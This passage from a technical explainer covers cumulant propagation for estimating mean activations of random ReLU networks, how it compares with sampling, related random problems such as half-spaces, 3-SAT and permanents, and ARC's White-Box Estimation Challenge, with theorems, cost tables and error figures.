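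For a given tolerance ε, the estimator sets K to the smallest integer for which 1/n^K ≤ ε². Since K − 1 does not satisfy this inequality, 1/ε² is greater than n^(K−1). The sampling time n²/ε² is therefore greater than n^(K+1), the basic algorithm's running time. Similarly, n/ε² is greater than n^K, the factorized version's running time when K ≥ 3. The next table shows how the running times grow with width, omitting constant factors.

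| Squared tolerance ε² | K | Sampling | Basic | Factorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n^(−1.5) | 2 | n^3.5 | n³ | n³ |
| n^(−2) | 2 | n⁴ | n³ | n³ |
| n^(−2.5) | 3 | n^4.5 | n⁴ | n³ |
| n^(−3) | 3 | n⁵ | n⁴ | n³ |
| n^(−3.1) | 4 | n^5.1 | n⁵ | n⁴ |

The first row shows why Theorem 5.2 needs its extra condition. At that tolerance the theorem would require a running time of n^2.5, but covariance propagation takes n³ and factorization does not help when K = 2. The table also shows that the guarantee is conservative. When ε² is exactly n⁻³, the factorized version is faster than sampling by a factor of n², and this factor falls to little more than n just after K has to increase.

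Both theorems concern the squared error averaged over random weights, so individual networks can have larger errors. But since squared errors are never negative, at most 1 percent of networks can have a squared error more than 100 times the average.

The condition on how fast the tolerance shrinks keeps K bounded. If K grew without limit, so would the constants in the error and the running time, and the proof does not control their growth. The theorems therefore do not cover a network of fixed width as ε goes to zero, where sampling continues to improve with more inputs. The matching sampling principle requires an estimator to match sampling at every tolerance, so even for polynomial activations the theorems establish only part of it. Wu and colleagues list narrow networks and very deep networks as open problems.

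### How the proof works

Let Δ be the difference between a true cumulant and its estimate. The proof shows, layer by layer, that the average of Δ² is at most of order 1/n^K for every cumulant of the pre-activations. At the input, Δ is zero because the cumulants are known exactly.

The nonlinear step creates new errors by omitting diagrams, though the algorithm omits only those that are small enough. The step also passes on existing errors. If we write each estimated cumulant in a diagram as the true cumulant minus its error Δ and multiply out, the estimated diagram differs from the true one by a sum of terms that each contain at least one Δ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality separates the Δs from the true cumulants in each term. We can bound the part with the true cumulants because a connected sum of their products grows no faster than n, which also gives the bounds on individual cumulants.

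The remaining step is to check that the weights do not amplify the errors by more than a constant factor. As in the proof of the bounds on cumulants, averaging over the weights leaves only terms in which the weights match in pairs, with a factor of 2/n for each pair. Each pair also leaves one free index with n possible values, so the powers of n cancel and the squared error grows by at most a constant factor. These factors can compound across layers, but the combined factor is still constant when the number of layers is fixed. The full proof bounds higher powers of Δ as well as its square, since the nonlinear step can multiply errors together.

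### Why the theorems do not cover ReLU

ReLU, GELU and tanh are the three activation functions in Wu and colleagues' experiments, and none of them is a polynomial. Their technical supplement does contain a more general result. It shows that the basic algorithm has a squared error of order 1/n^K for any activation functions that meet two assumptions. One is that connected sums of cumulants grow no faster than n, as they do for polynomials. The other is a condition called tameness, which requires that

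- truncating the diagram formula leaves an error no larger than the omitted diagrams are expected to be,
- the Hermite coefficients stay bounded on average as the width grows, and
- small errors in a neuron's mean and variance cause only small errors in its Hermite coefficients.

For a polynomial, the diagram formula has finitely many terms and the Hermite coefficients are polynomials in the mean and variance, so all three conditions follow from the bounds on cumulants. For ReLU, the Hermite coefficients can diverge as the variance approaches zero. The fourth coefficient of a neuron with mean zero is −1/(σ³√(2π)), which is a thousand times larger in magnitude at σ = 0.1 than at σ = 1. Neurons with such small variances should be very rare in wide random networks, but a proof has to show that they are rare enough not to dominate the average.

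Truncation is also a problem because the formula for ReLU has infinitely many terms, and Wu and colleagues do not expect it to converge at a fixed width. They expect it to be an asymptotic expansion, in which any fixed number of terms becomes accurate at the predicted rate as the width n grows, even if adding terms at one width eventually makes the estimate worse. Wu and colleagues think the theory of Edgeworth expansions, which refine the central limit theorem with higher cumulants, would apply to this series, but they have not carried out the analysis. They also do not have a complete proof that tame functions satisfy the assumption about sums of cumulants.

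They nevertheless believe that, with more work, the theorems would extend to essentially any activation function that grows no faster than a polynomial, including ReLU. For now, the evidence that the error falls as 1/n^K in ReLU networks comes from experiments.

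## How cumulant propagation compares with sampling in experiments

Wu and colleagues tested their algorithms on random ReLU networks because the two theorems don't cover ReLU or give a width at which cumulant propagation starts to outperform sampling. The networks had widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers, and K ranged from 1 to 4.

The experiments used five random networks at each width, with shallower networks formed by stopping after fewer layers. Results at different depths share weights, so one unusual network affects all of them. At width 256, each reported error is an average over 5 × 256 = 1,280 outputs.

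### What each method costs

The table computes each method's FLOPs from the two largest terms in Wu and colleagues' operation counts, for width 256 and 4 hidden layers. One forward pass takes 655,360 FLOPs, so dividing a method's FLOPs by this gives the number of samples that use the same compute. The last column is the variance-normalized error of sampling with that many samples, which the method has to beat.

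| Method | FLOPs | Samples at equal cost | Error of those samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean propagation (K = 1) | 1.1 × 10⁶ | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Covariance propagation (K = 2) | 4.8 × 10⁸ | 730 | 1.4 × 10⁻³ |
| Augmented, K = 2 | 7.8 × 10⁸ | 1,200 | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Factorized, K = 3 | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | 16,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Factorized augmented, K = 3 | 3.7 × 10¹⁰ | 57,000 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Basic, K = 3 | 5.7 × 10¹⁰ | 87,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
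| Factorized, K = 4 | 2.1 × 10¹² | 3.2 million | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Basic, K = 4 | 9.3 × 10¹² | 14 million | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Factorized augmented, K = 4 | 2.2 × 10¹³ | 34 million | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |

At K = 4, the factorized augmented version takes almost 11 times as much compute as the factorized version, so it's worth using only if it reduces the error by at least the same factor.

Factorization saves less computation in narrower networks. Judging by the operation counts for K = 3 at width 64, it appears to save none in networks with more than about 12 layers.

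### Gains at width 256

The error of sampling is inversely proportional to its compute, so a 100-fold gain over sampling means an error 100 times smaller with the same compute or, equivalently, the same error with 1/100 of the compute.

Wu and colleagues report that the factorized and factorized augmented versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with 2 hidden layers and around 10 to 100 with 4. With 8 hidden layers, they begin to do worse than sampling at K = 4. For the 4-layer networks, the Alignment Research Center adds that its best algorithms beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute, which is the whole range of the table, from mean propagation to the most compute-intensive version with K = 4.

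Given the table, a gain of 10 to 100 with 4 hidden layers implies that the factorized version has a normalized error of roughly 6 × 10⁻⁷ to 6 × 10⁻⁶ for K = 3, and 3 × 10⁻⁹ to 3 × 10⁻⁸ for K = 4. With 2 hidden layers, factorized K = 3 takes about as much compute as 8,400 samples, so a gain of 1,000 implies an error of about 10⁻⁷.

The reference values come from 2³⁴ samples, which limits how large a gain the experiment can detect. With 2 hidden layers, the factorized augmented version with K = 4 takes as much compute as 26 million samples. Even a perfect estimate would appear only about 660 times better than sampling with the same compute, so the true gain could be larger than the measured one.

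Wu and colleagues also tried a quasi-random sampling method that was 1 to 10 times as good as plain Monte Carlo. That improvement could cancel cumulant propagation's smallest gains at 4 layers, but not those at 2 layers.

The public contest provides a separate check on networks with 8 layers. Over 100 contest networks of width 256, AIcrowd gives typical squared errors of 0.83 for always answering zero, 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ for mean propagation and 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ for covariance propagation. These errors are not divided by the variance, which is about 0.17, because the average square of an activation is about 1 at every layer and the squared mean accounts for 0.83 of this. AIcrowd's estimate that reference values from a billion samples have an error of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ implies a similar variance of 0.2.

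Sampling would therefore need about 230 inputs to match mean propagation and 4,600 to match covariance propagation. By AIcrowd's count, the two methods take 2.7 million and 404 million FLOPs, or about 2.6 and 385 forward passes. Mean propagation is thus nearly 90 times as efficient as sampling, and covariance propagation is about 12 times as efficient. At 8 layers, the simplest methods still beat sampling easily, though the most elaborate ones do not.

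### Error and width

The theory's central prediction is that the squared error falls as 1/n^K, so doubling the width n should divide it by 2 for mean propagation (K = 1), by 4 for covariance propagation (K = 2), by 8 for K = 3 and by 16 for K = 4. Wu and colleagues tested this with the basic version of cumulant propagation on networks with 4 hidden layers, and the errors closely followed the predicted curves at the larger widths.

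This is the best evidence that the rate proved for polynomials also holds for ReLU. It covers a limited range of widths, since the widest networks have 256 neurons and the narrowest don't follow the curves. Wu and colleagues drew each predicted curve through the result for the widest network and compared the slopes by eye, without estimating an exponent from the data.

The rate also determines how the advantage over sampling depends on width. For K ≥ 3, the factorized version takes on the order of n^K FLOPs at fixed depth, and its error is of order 1/n^K. Sampling needs about n^K inputs, at n² FLOPs each, to reach the same error. This advantage therefore grows as n² whatever the value of K, although a higher K allows smaller errors.

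### Removing the two corrections

Wu and colleagues also ran the algorithm without two corrections, power cumulants and, for odd K, the full trace. As the error analysis predicts, the error no longer fell with width for any K. At width 256, with 2 to 12 hidden layers, this version was much less accurate than the full algorithm and was not competitive with sampling.

With K = 2 and 2 hidden layers, covariance propagation without power cumulants underestimates the variances, which makes the mean activations in the second layer too small. We estimate that in a wide network this leaves a variance-normalized error of about 0.006 in the output. Sampling reaches the same error with about 160 inputs.

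At width 256, covariance propagation takes about as much compute as 600 forward passes on this network, so sampling would be almost four times as accurate for the same compute. Covariance propagation does even worse against sampling in a wider network, because its error stays at 0.006 while the compute it needs, measured in forward passes, grows in proportion to the width.

For even K, the two versions differ only in the power cumulants, so the results for K = 2 and K = 4 show that these are essential. For K = 1 (mean propagation), they differ only in the trace, so the result shows that the trace is essential there. At K = 3, Wu and colleagues removed both corrections at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. According to the theory, the error would still fall as 1/n² if only the trace were omitted, so removing the power cumulants is probably what stops it from falling.

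### GELU and tanh

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with the activation functions GELU and tanh. GELU is the function zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is less than z, and tanh has outputs between −1 and 1.

Each function needs weights of a suitable size. For GELU, they used the general form of He initialization, which sets the variance of the weights after the first layer to

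$$\frac{1}{n\,\mathbb E[\phi(Z)^2]},\qquad Z\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

For ReLU this gives the usual 2/n, and for GELU about 2.35/n. For tanh, the experiments used a critical initialization, which chooses the variances of the weights and biases so that signals keep a constant size and small differences between inputs neither grow nor shrink quickly with depth. The algorithm handles biases easily because adding a constant to a neuron changes its mean but no other cumulant.

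The results for both functions were qualitatively similar to those for ReLU, so the method's success does not depend on the exact formulas available for ReLU or on ReLU's outputs being nonnegative. But the experiment doesn't test whether the method works for other kinds of weights, because these networks also have independent Gaussian weights.

### Why depth is a problem

The variance-normalized error of sampling is 1/N at any depth. The error of cumulant propagation grows with depth, because each layer introduces new errors and passes on the old ones. From a heuristic analysis, Wu and colleagues conjecture that this error is at most c_K(L/n)^K, where the constant c_K depends only on K. Their measurements at width 256 roughly agree with this limit, since the error in the deeper networks grows about as fast as L^K.

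If this formula is right, cumulant propagation quickly loses its advantage as depth increases. Going from 2 to 8 hidden layers multiplies the error by 4^K, which is 64 for K = 3 and 256 for K = 4. Compute also grows as L² for the factorized version, but only as L + 1 for a forward pass.

If the factorized version is 1,000 times as efficient as sampling on networks with 2 hidden layers, the formula and the operation counts predict the following gains for deeper networks of width 256.

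| Hidden layers | Predicted gain, K = 3 | Predicted gain, K = 4 | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 (assumed) | 1,000 (assumed) | Around 1,000 |
| 4 | 65 | 32 | Around 10 to 100 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | Loses to sampling once K reaches 4 |

The agreement is better than one could expect, given that the measured errors follow L^K only in the deeper networks and the starting value is approximate. Still, the calculation shows that no separate cause is needed to explain the failure at 8 layers.

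Wu and colleagues expect their methods to beat sampling again at 8 layers if the network is wide enough, but they did not test widths above 256. The gain for the factorized version is roughly proportional to n²/L^(K+1), so a network with twice the depth needs to be about 4 times as wide for K = 3, and almost 6 times as wide for K = 4, to keep the same gain.

If depth grows in proportion to width, L/n stays the same, so width no longer helps. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives this as an example where matching sampling is still an open problem. In its announcement of the contest, ARC says its methods "break down as the depth grows" and that it is very confident they can be significantly improved. Wu and colleagues believe an analytic algorithm whose error does not grow with depth is possible, though they do not describe one.

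The normalized error grows with depth partly because its denominator, the output variance, shrinks. Deeper ReLU networks give more similar outputs for different inputs, and the variance falls from about 1.01 with 2 hidden layers to 0.33 with 8. The same absolute error therefore gives a normalized error about three times as large. The lower variance does help sampling, which needs fewer inputs to estimate an average to a given absolute accuracy.

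The rest of the growth comes from errors that accumulate across layers. Henry (2026), a contestant, found in *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32* that with K = 2, the last layer's calculation has only about 1/50 of the full error if it starts from the true means and covariances.

### Narrow networks

Wu and colleagues found that tracking more cumulants can make the estimates worse in narrow networks, mainly when the networks are also deep. Some configurations had variance-normalized errors above 10, so a single forward pass on a random input would give an estimate at least ten times as good.

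The formula for the error suggests why. Raising K by one multiplies the error by L/n and by the ratio of constants c_(K+1)/c_K. With width 256 and 4 hidden layers, L/n is 1/64, so the error falls unless the constant grows by a factor of 64 or more. With width 16 and 12 hidden layers, L/n is 3/4, so an increase of one third in the constant is enough to cancel the benefit.

The algorithm keeps diagrams according to how quickly they shrink as the width grows. At width 16, a diagram of order 1/n² with a large coefficient can be bigger than one of order 1/n with a small coefficient. The algorithm may then keep a large positive term and drop the negative term that would have nearly cancelled it. A longer expansion gives more opportunities for this, and the expansion for ReLU probably does not converge at a fixed width.

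Cumulant propagation is more robust at low orders. For a small training experiment, Wu and colleagues used covariance propagation on networks with hidden layers of 8 and 16 neurons, and report a good mean squared error even at width 8.

These failures matter for the matching sampling principle because increasing K is the only way to make cumulant propagation more accurate on a given network. If a higher K stops helping, the method has a minimum error, and sampling will beat it with enough inputs. Wu and colleagues find that their methods match or exceed sampling as the width grows, for any fixed depth and K, but that result doesn't help someone who needs a more accurate estimate for a network of fixed size.

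### Running time

The analytic methods did less well against sampling when the budget was time instead of FLOPs. Wu and colleagues timed PyTorch implementations on Nvidia B200 GPUs, again at width 256. The analytic methods still beat sampling on networks with 2 hidden layers, but by a smaller margin than with a FLOP budget, and they usually did worse than sampling on deeper networks.

Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to their inefficient Python code, which does redundant work on symmetric tables. They expect better code to close most of the gap, but they have not written it, so their explanation is untested.

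Henry's experience gives the explanation some support. Under his direction, the AI model Claude wrote a separate program for propagating means and covariances, and most of the time that the contest counted in addition to FLOPs was Python overhead in the loops over layers. Batching operations in an earlier version had cut this extra time roughly tenfold. But the program tracks only means and covariances, so it avoids the large tables that take up most of the compute at K = 3 and K = 4.

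The operation counts suggest that some of the gap would remain at this width. For the basic version with 4 hidden layers, multiplying by the weights accounts for about 70 percent of the FLOPs at K = 3 and 59 percent at K = 4. Most of the rest goes to the nonlinear step, which consists largely of entrywise operations. GPUs run these far less efficiently than matrix multiplications because most of the time goes to moving numbers to and from memory. The nonlinear step's share shrinks as the width grows, so optimized code should come closest to the FLOP counts on networks wider than any in these experiments.

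## Other random problems: half-spaces, satisfiability and permanents

Random MLPs are one of several random problems on which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tried to match sampling. Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026), describe a group of problems that share the form

$$M(c,x)=F(c_1,x)\,F(c_2,x)\cdots F(c_k,x).$$

Here c₁, …, c_k are random data that define one instance of the problem, and F is a simple function. The task is to estimate the average of M over a random input x. Different choices of F give the volume of an intersection of half-spaces, the number of solutions of a logical formula, and the permanent of a matrix. As with random MLPs, the estimator has to work without an explanation.

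### Half-spaces and threshold units

The half-space of a vector v contains every x with v·x ≥ 0. Given k random vectors v₁, …, v_k in n dimensions, the problem is to estimate the probability p that a random vector x lies in all k half-spaces. Only direction matters, so the vectors can be standard Gaussian or uniform on the unit sphere.

Let h_t(x) be a threshold unit, a neuron that outputs 1 (on) if v_t·x ≥ 0 and 0 (off) otherwise. The product h₁(x)⋯h_k(x) equals 1 only when every unit is on, so p is the average output of a one-layer network that multiplies the outputs of its threshold units. It is also the probability that all k neurons of a random ReLU layer are on. Replacing x with −x turns this into the probability that the layer outputs only zeros.

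On average over the vectors, p is 2⁻ᵏ, but its value in one instance depends on the angles between them. For two unit vectors at an angle θ, with ρ = v₁·v₂ = cos θ,

$$p=\frac{\pi-\theta}{2\pi}=\frac14+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}.$$

A similar formula exists for three vectors, but no elementary formula is known for four or more in general.

### Taking in one factor at a time

The Alignment Research Center's method builds up an approximation to the product one half-space at a time:

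1. Start with the constant function H̃₀ = 1.
2. For t = 1, …, k, multiply H̃_{t−1} by h_t, and replace the result with the polynomial H̃_t of degree at most d that has the smallest mean squared error over random x.
3. Return the exact mean of H̃_k.

We can work through k = 2 by hand with d = 1 and a Gaussian x. The Hermite coefficients of a threshold unit of degrees 0 and 1 are 1/2 and 1/√(2π), so the first polynomial is

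$$\tilde H_1(x)=\frac12+\frac{v_1\cdot x}{\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

The next step multiplies this by h₂. The constant contributes 1/2 × 1/2 to the mean. In the other term, only the part of v₁ that points along v₂ matters, and E[(v₁·x) h₂(x)] = ρ/√(2π). The mean is therefore

$$\frac14+\frac{\rho}{2\pi}.$$

Replacing the product with H̃₂ does not change this, because a best polynomial approximation always has the same mean as the original function.

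The exact formula replaces ρ with arcsin ρ = ρ + ρ³/6 + 3ρ⁵/40 + ⋯, and a polynomial of degree d reproduces this series up to the ρᵈ term. Two vectors in the plane at an angle of 60 degrees have ρ = 1/2, which gives the following estimates.

| Degree d | Estimate of p |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2500 |
| 1 | 0.3296 |
| 3 | 0.3329 |
| 5 | 0.3333 |
| Exact | 1/3 |

With a third vector, the algorithm has to use an approximate running product. For d = 1, this is

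$$\tilde H_2(x)=\frac14+\frac{\rho_{12}}{2\pi}+\frac{(v_1+v_2)\cdot x}{2\sqrt{2\pi}},$$

where ρ₁₂ = v₁·v₂. Multiplying by h₃ and taking the mean gives 1/8 + (ρ₁₂ + ρ₁₃ + ρ₂₃)/(4π). For three vectors in space at 60 degrees to one another, this is 0.244, and the true probability is 1/4.

ARC measures the squared error over the unit sphere instead. In the plane this changes the first-degree estimate for two vectors from 0.330 to 0.351. In high dimensions the two versions give almost the same estimate, because Gaussian vectors all have nearly the same length.

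### How the tolerance sets the degree

For a tolerance ε in n dimensions, ARC takes the degree d to be the largest integer with nᵈ ≤ 1/ε². At ε = 0.01, where sampling would use 10,000 inputs, d is 2 in 100 dimensions and 3 in 20 dimensions.

This rule keeps the polynomial small enough to store. A polynomial of degree d in n variables has about nᵈ/d! coefficients, or 5,151 for n = 100 and d = 2. The rule also keeps the error small enough. For two random vectors, ρ is typically about 1/√n, so the square of an omitted term in ρ^(d+1) is of order 1/n^(d+1). This is less than ε² because d is the largest integer that satisfies the rule.

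With more vectors, the algorithm has to decide what to discard before it has taken in the remaining factors. Let g be the running product before simplification, g̃ the simplified version, and f the product of the m factors still to come. Discarding δ = g − g̃ changes the answer by E_x[f(x)δ(x)]. The algorithm does not look at f at this point, but the distribution of f is known, so we can calculate the expected square of the change:

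$$\mathbb E_f\Big[\mathbb E_x[f(x)\delta(x)]^2\Big]=\mathbb E_{x,x'}\big[\delta(x)\,K(x,x')\,\delta(x')\big],\qquad K(x,x')=\mathbb E_f[f(x)f(x')].$$

The best simplification keeps the part of g that lies along the eigenfunctions of K with the largest eigenvalues. ARC calls this mechanistic L² sketching.

For half-spaces, K(x, x′) is the two-vector formula raised to the power m, where ρ is now the cosine of the angle between x and x′. Because K depends only on this angle, its eigenfunctions on the sphere are polynomials called spherical harmonics, and all those of the same degree have the same eigenvalue. There are about nʲ/j! spherical harmonics of degree j. The eigenvalues add up to E[f²], which is 2⁻ᵐ, so the eigenvalue for degree j is at most about 2⁻ᵐ j!/nʲ.

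The mean square of g is at most 2^(m−k) on average, so discarding everything above degree d adds a squared error of at most about 2⁻ᵏ(d+1)!/n^(d+1). Sampling has a squared error of about 2⁻ᵏε². This short calculation gives the right dependence on n, but its bound is too large by factors of (d+1)! and up to k² when we add the errors of all k steps.

Finding each polynomial by ordinary linear regression is slow, because it requires multiplying a vector of about 1/ε² numbers by a square matrix, which takes about 1/ε⁴ operations. ARC reduces the total running time to O(k(log 1/ε)²/ε²) by using Hermite polynomials instead of plain powers. Sampling takes O(kn/ε²), so ARC's method is faster in high dimensions unless 1/ε exceeds about 2^√n. ARC reported in 2025 that the method is competitive with sampling in theory and in practice, but neither of its posts gives measured errors.

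A low degree is enough even though the polynomials can be poor approximations to the half-spaces themselves. The straight-line approximation to one threshold unit leaves 36 percent of its variance unexplained. The 2026 paper *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* guarantees that, for any choice of k half-spaces, a polynomial with a degree of order log k × log(1/τ)/τ² approximates the function itself with an average absolute error of about τ. At τ = 0.01, the factor 1/τ² alone is 10,000. The random problem needs a far lower degree because random later factors barely overlap with the parts that the algorithm discards.

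### Comparison with layerwise propagation

Both methods are deduction-projection estimators. Gabriel Wu (2025) explains in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* that such estimators would give the exact answer without their simplifications. Covariance propagation simplifies the distribution of a layer's activations, while the half-space method keeps the exact distribution of x and replaces a function of x with the closest polynomial.

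Errors are easier to analyse here than in an MLP, where the nonlinear steps can multiply them together. In the half-space problem, every step between simplifications is linear in the running product, so the total error is exactly the sum of the terms E_x[f(x)δ(x)], one for each simplification.

With two threshold units, the methods give the same answer. Covariance propagation estimates the covariance of the outputs as ρ/(2π), and adding the product of their means gives 1/4 + ρ/(2π) again. But with many units, computing the mean of the product from cumulants requires summing over ways of grouping the outputs. With 20 units there are about 24 billion groupings, even if we keep only means and covariances. Multiplying in one factor at a time avoids this sum.

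Gabriel Wu also describes a version of covariance propagation that applies the ReLU to one neuron at a time and fits a new Gaussian after each. This makes each covariance easy to calculate, but he expects the estimates to be less accurate because the method makes many more simplifications. He adds that cumulant propagation beyond second order does not correspond neatly to projecting onto a simpler set of distributions. In practice, ARC combines the exact step and the simplification into a single approximate step.

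### Random 3-SAT

A 3-CNF formula is a list of k clauses, such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", that must all be true. #3-SAT is the problem of counting the assignments of n true-or-false variables that satisfy the formula. Dividing this count by 2ⁿ gives the probability p that a random assignment satisfies the formula. This probability is the average, over all assignments, of a product with one factor per clause.

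If we write true as 1 and false as −1, the clause "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" becomes the polynomial

$$\frac78+\frac{x_1+x_2+x_3}{8}-\frac{x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_3}{8}+\frac{x_1x_2x_3}{8}.$$

Negating a variable changes the sign of every term that contains it. When this clause is multiplied by "x₁ or x₄ or x₅", the constant terms contribute 49/64 to the mean and the shared x₁ adds 1/64, which gives the exact probability that both clauses hold, 25/32. If the second clause contained "not x₁" instead of x₁, the correction would be −1/64.

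Each random clause raises the degree of the running product by at most three, but the product still becomes too large to store. The solution is again to keep only the low-degree terms. K(x, x′) depends only on how many variables differ between two assignments, so its eigenfunctions are products of distinct variables, and each eigenvalue depends only on the number of variables in the product. A note by Wilson Wu treats half-spaces and 3-SAT together using the theory of Gelfand pairs, which covers problems with this kind of symmetry.

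Another algorithm in Mike Winer's note simulates random walks. If we choose one term from each clause and multiply them, the product has a nonzero mean only when every variable appears an even number of times. We can therefore treat the choices as a walk through sets of variables that has to return to the empty set. The algorithm allows coefficients of any magnitude, as long as each factor has few of them and their signs are random.

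According to ARC, the half-space algorithm and both 3-SAT algorithms roughly match or outperform sampling, up to logarithmic factors. But for 3-SAT, matching sampling is a demanding test only when there are enough samples to find some solutions. With 100 variables and 100 clauses, the average p is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, so sampling 10,000 assignments will usually find no solutions. Always answering zero has a mean squared error about 50 times smaller than sampling's, because when sampling does occasionally find a solution, its estimate is at least 10⁻⁴. Matching sampling is similarly easy for half-spaces when 2ᵏ is much larger than the number of samples.

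Chatterjee, Coja-Oghlan and colleagues (2025), in *The Random k-SAT Gibbs Uniqueness Threshold Revisited*, prove that an expression from statistical physics gives the number of satisfying assignments of random formulas, up to a certain ratio of clauses to variables. Their result describes what is typical at a given ratio, whereas the estimator has to account for the particular clauses of the formula it is given.

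### Permanents

The permanent of an n × n matrix is like its determinant, but without the minus signs. In the 3 × 3 case, which Ji, Jin and Lu (2021), in *Approximating Permanent of Random Matrices with Vanishing Mean*, write out in full, it is

$$\begin{aligned}&a_{11}a_{22}a_{33}+a_{11}a_{23}a_{32}+a_{12}a_{21}a_{33}\\&+a_{12}a_{23}a_{31}+a_{13}a_{21}a_{32}+a_{13}a_{22}a_{31}.\end{aligned}$$

Each term contains one entry from every row and every column, so there is one term for each of the n! permutations. The permanent divided by n! is therefore the average, over a random permutation, of a product with one factor per row.

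In 2025, the Alignment Research Center listed permanents of random sign matrices, whose entries are independently 1 or −1, among the problems its polynomial approach had solved. Its 2026 post calls this case trivial. Any two terms differ in at least one entry, so they are uncorrelated, and knowing some terms gives no reason to change the default guess of zero for the others. A mechanistic estimator can add up as many terms as time allows and count the rest as zero. For a 3 × 3 matrix, using four of the six terms this way estimates the average of all six with a mean squared error of 2/36, or about 0.056. Sampling four random permutations gives 0.21.

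The argument must change if the matrix is symmetric, because a permutation and its inverse then give the same term. For a 3 × 3 matrix, for example, a₁₂a₂₃a₃₁ equals a₁₃a₂₁a₃₂. *On the permanent of a random symmetric matrix* (2020) proves that the permanent of a random symmetric sign matrix almost always has magnitude n^(n/2+o(n)). This is the same leading growth as √(n!), the typical size for independent entries. The result does not determine the permanent's sign.

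Matrices with random entries of 0 and 1 are harder. All the terms are nonnegative, and two terms that share an entry are positively correlated. The average term has expected value 2⁻ⁿ, but always guessing this value leaves a mean squared error of about (e − 1) × 4⁻ⁿ for large n, a typical error of 130 percent of the guess. Much of the error comes from variation in the number of ones. Adding 2/n of the original guess for each 1 above the expected n²/2, and subtracting the same amount for each 1 below, lowers the mean squared error to about (e − 2) × 4⁻ⁿ, a typical error of 85 percent.

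The symmetry of the permanent problem does not quite fit the theory of Gelfand pairs, so Wilson Wu's note on permanents treats it separately. This is the one case where ARC says its methods are further behind sampling.

Plain sampling is also a weak baseline here. On average, only one permutation in 2ⁿ gives a nonzero term, so a relative error of ε takes about 2ⁿ/ε² samples. The Godsil–Gutman algorithm instead gives each 1 in the matrix a random sign and squares the determinant. The average of this square is the permanent. According to *Singular Values of Gaussian Matrices and Permanent Estimators* (2013), a variant of this algorithm achieves a relative error of ε on certain dense random matrices in time polynomial in n. The matching sampling principle would require a mechanistic estimator to match this method too.

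### Half-spaces with less symmetry

The half-space method relies on every direction being equally likely. ARC believes it can also handle vectors drawn from a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance aI + bμμᵀ, where a and b are numbers and I is the identity matrix. These vectors may be more or less likely to point along μ, but their distribution is otherwise symmetric around it. ARC has no solution for a general covariance matrix Σ. When the mean is zero, a change of coordinates makes the distribution of the vectors symmetric, but it gives x the covariance Σ.

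The problem is also unsolved for half-spaces chosen by a learning algorithm. Training could align the vectors in ways that almost never occur among random ones, and the terms that the estimation algorithm discards might then be large. ARC does not know whether an estimator would need an explanation learned alongside the vectors, or whether the problem is simple enough to solve without one. *Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, an account of ARC's research aims, includes a version of the 3-SAT problem for arbitrary formulas, in which the estimator receives an explanation. That version is still a conjecture and also requires a mechanistic way to measure how good an explanation is.

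## The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning contests, opened a public competition to find better methods than cumulant propagation. Contestants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the mean activation of every neuron within a FLOP budget. They may use any method, including sampling, though ARC strongly expected the best ones to avoid sampling entirely. In the first prize round, which used 32-layer networks, the best methods were mostly forms of sampling. Analytic entries have done much better in the second round, where the networks are wider and shallower.

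### Scoring and prizes

Only the last layer counts towards the ranking. The score on each test network is

$$\text{score}=\text{MSE}\times\max\Big(0.1,\ \frac{C}{B}\Big),$$

where MSE is the mean squared error over the last layer's neurons, C is the compute used and B is the budget. Lower scores are better. In an example from AIcrowd's *Scoring Model*, an error of 0.000967 with 30 percent of the budget gives a score of 0.00029. Using less than 10 percent brings no further discount.

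If a program exceeds the budget on a network, it gets the score of an all-zero answer for that network, with no discount. That score is about 0.96 for networks with 32 layers. One such failure among 50 networks would raise the average score by about 0.02, while good entries score around 10⁻⁷.

Plain sampling gets the same score for any number of samples that uses between 10 and 100 percent of the budget. N samples have an error of σ²/N and, at c FLOPs per forward pass, use a share Nc/B of the budget of B FLOPs. The score is the product of the two, σ²c/B, which doesn't depend on N. An entry with a lower score beats plain sampling.

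The reference values for the warm-up and Phase 1 come from about a billion sampled inputs per network, roughly 15,000 times as many as a contestant can sample within the contest's limits.

According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), Phase 1 has $50,000 in prizes: $25,000, $10,000 and $5,000 for the three best scores, and $10,000 for an algorithmic contribution. Each prize doubles in Phase 2. The contribution prize depends partly on how much the idea advances ARC's research, so an analytic entry could win it without having the best score.

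### Three rounds, three ratios of depth to width

| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width n | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers L | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| L/n | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| FLOP budget | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹² |
| Budget in forward passes | 65,000 | 65,000 | 66,000 |

Sampling can use about the same number of inputs in every round, but the conditions for analytic methods vary a lot. Wu and colleagues conjecture a limit on the normalized error that is proportional to (L/n)^K. From the warm-up to Phase 1, this limit rises by a factor of 16 for covariance propagation (K = 2) and 64 for K = 3. From Phase 1 to Phase 2, it falls by factors of 64 and 512, respectively. AIcrowd changed the network shape for Phase 2 to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive, while keeping enough layers for depth to remain a challenge.

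We have covariance propagation results for all three shapes. The warm-up error comes from AIcrowd, Henry measured the Phase 1 error on 40 networks, and the Phase 2 error is an official result. For Phases 1 and 2, we can calculate the output variance from the score of plain sampling.

| Round | Squared error | Output variance | Normalized error |
|---|---|---|---|
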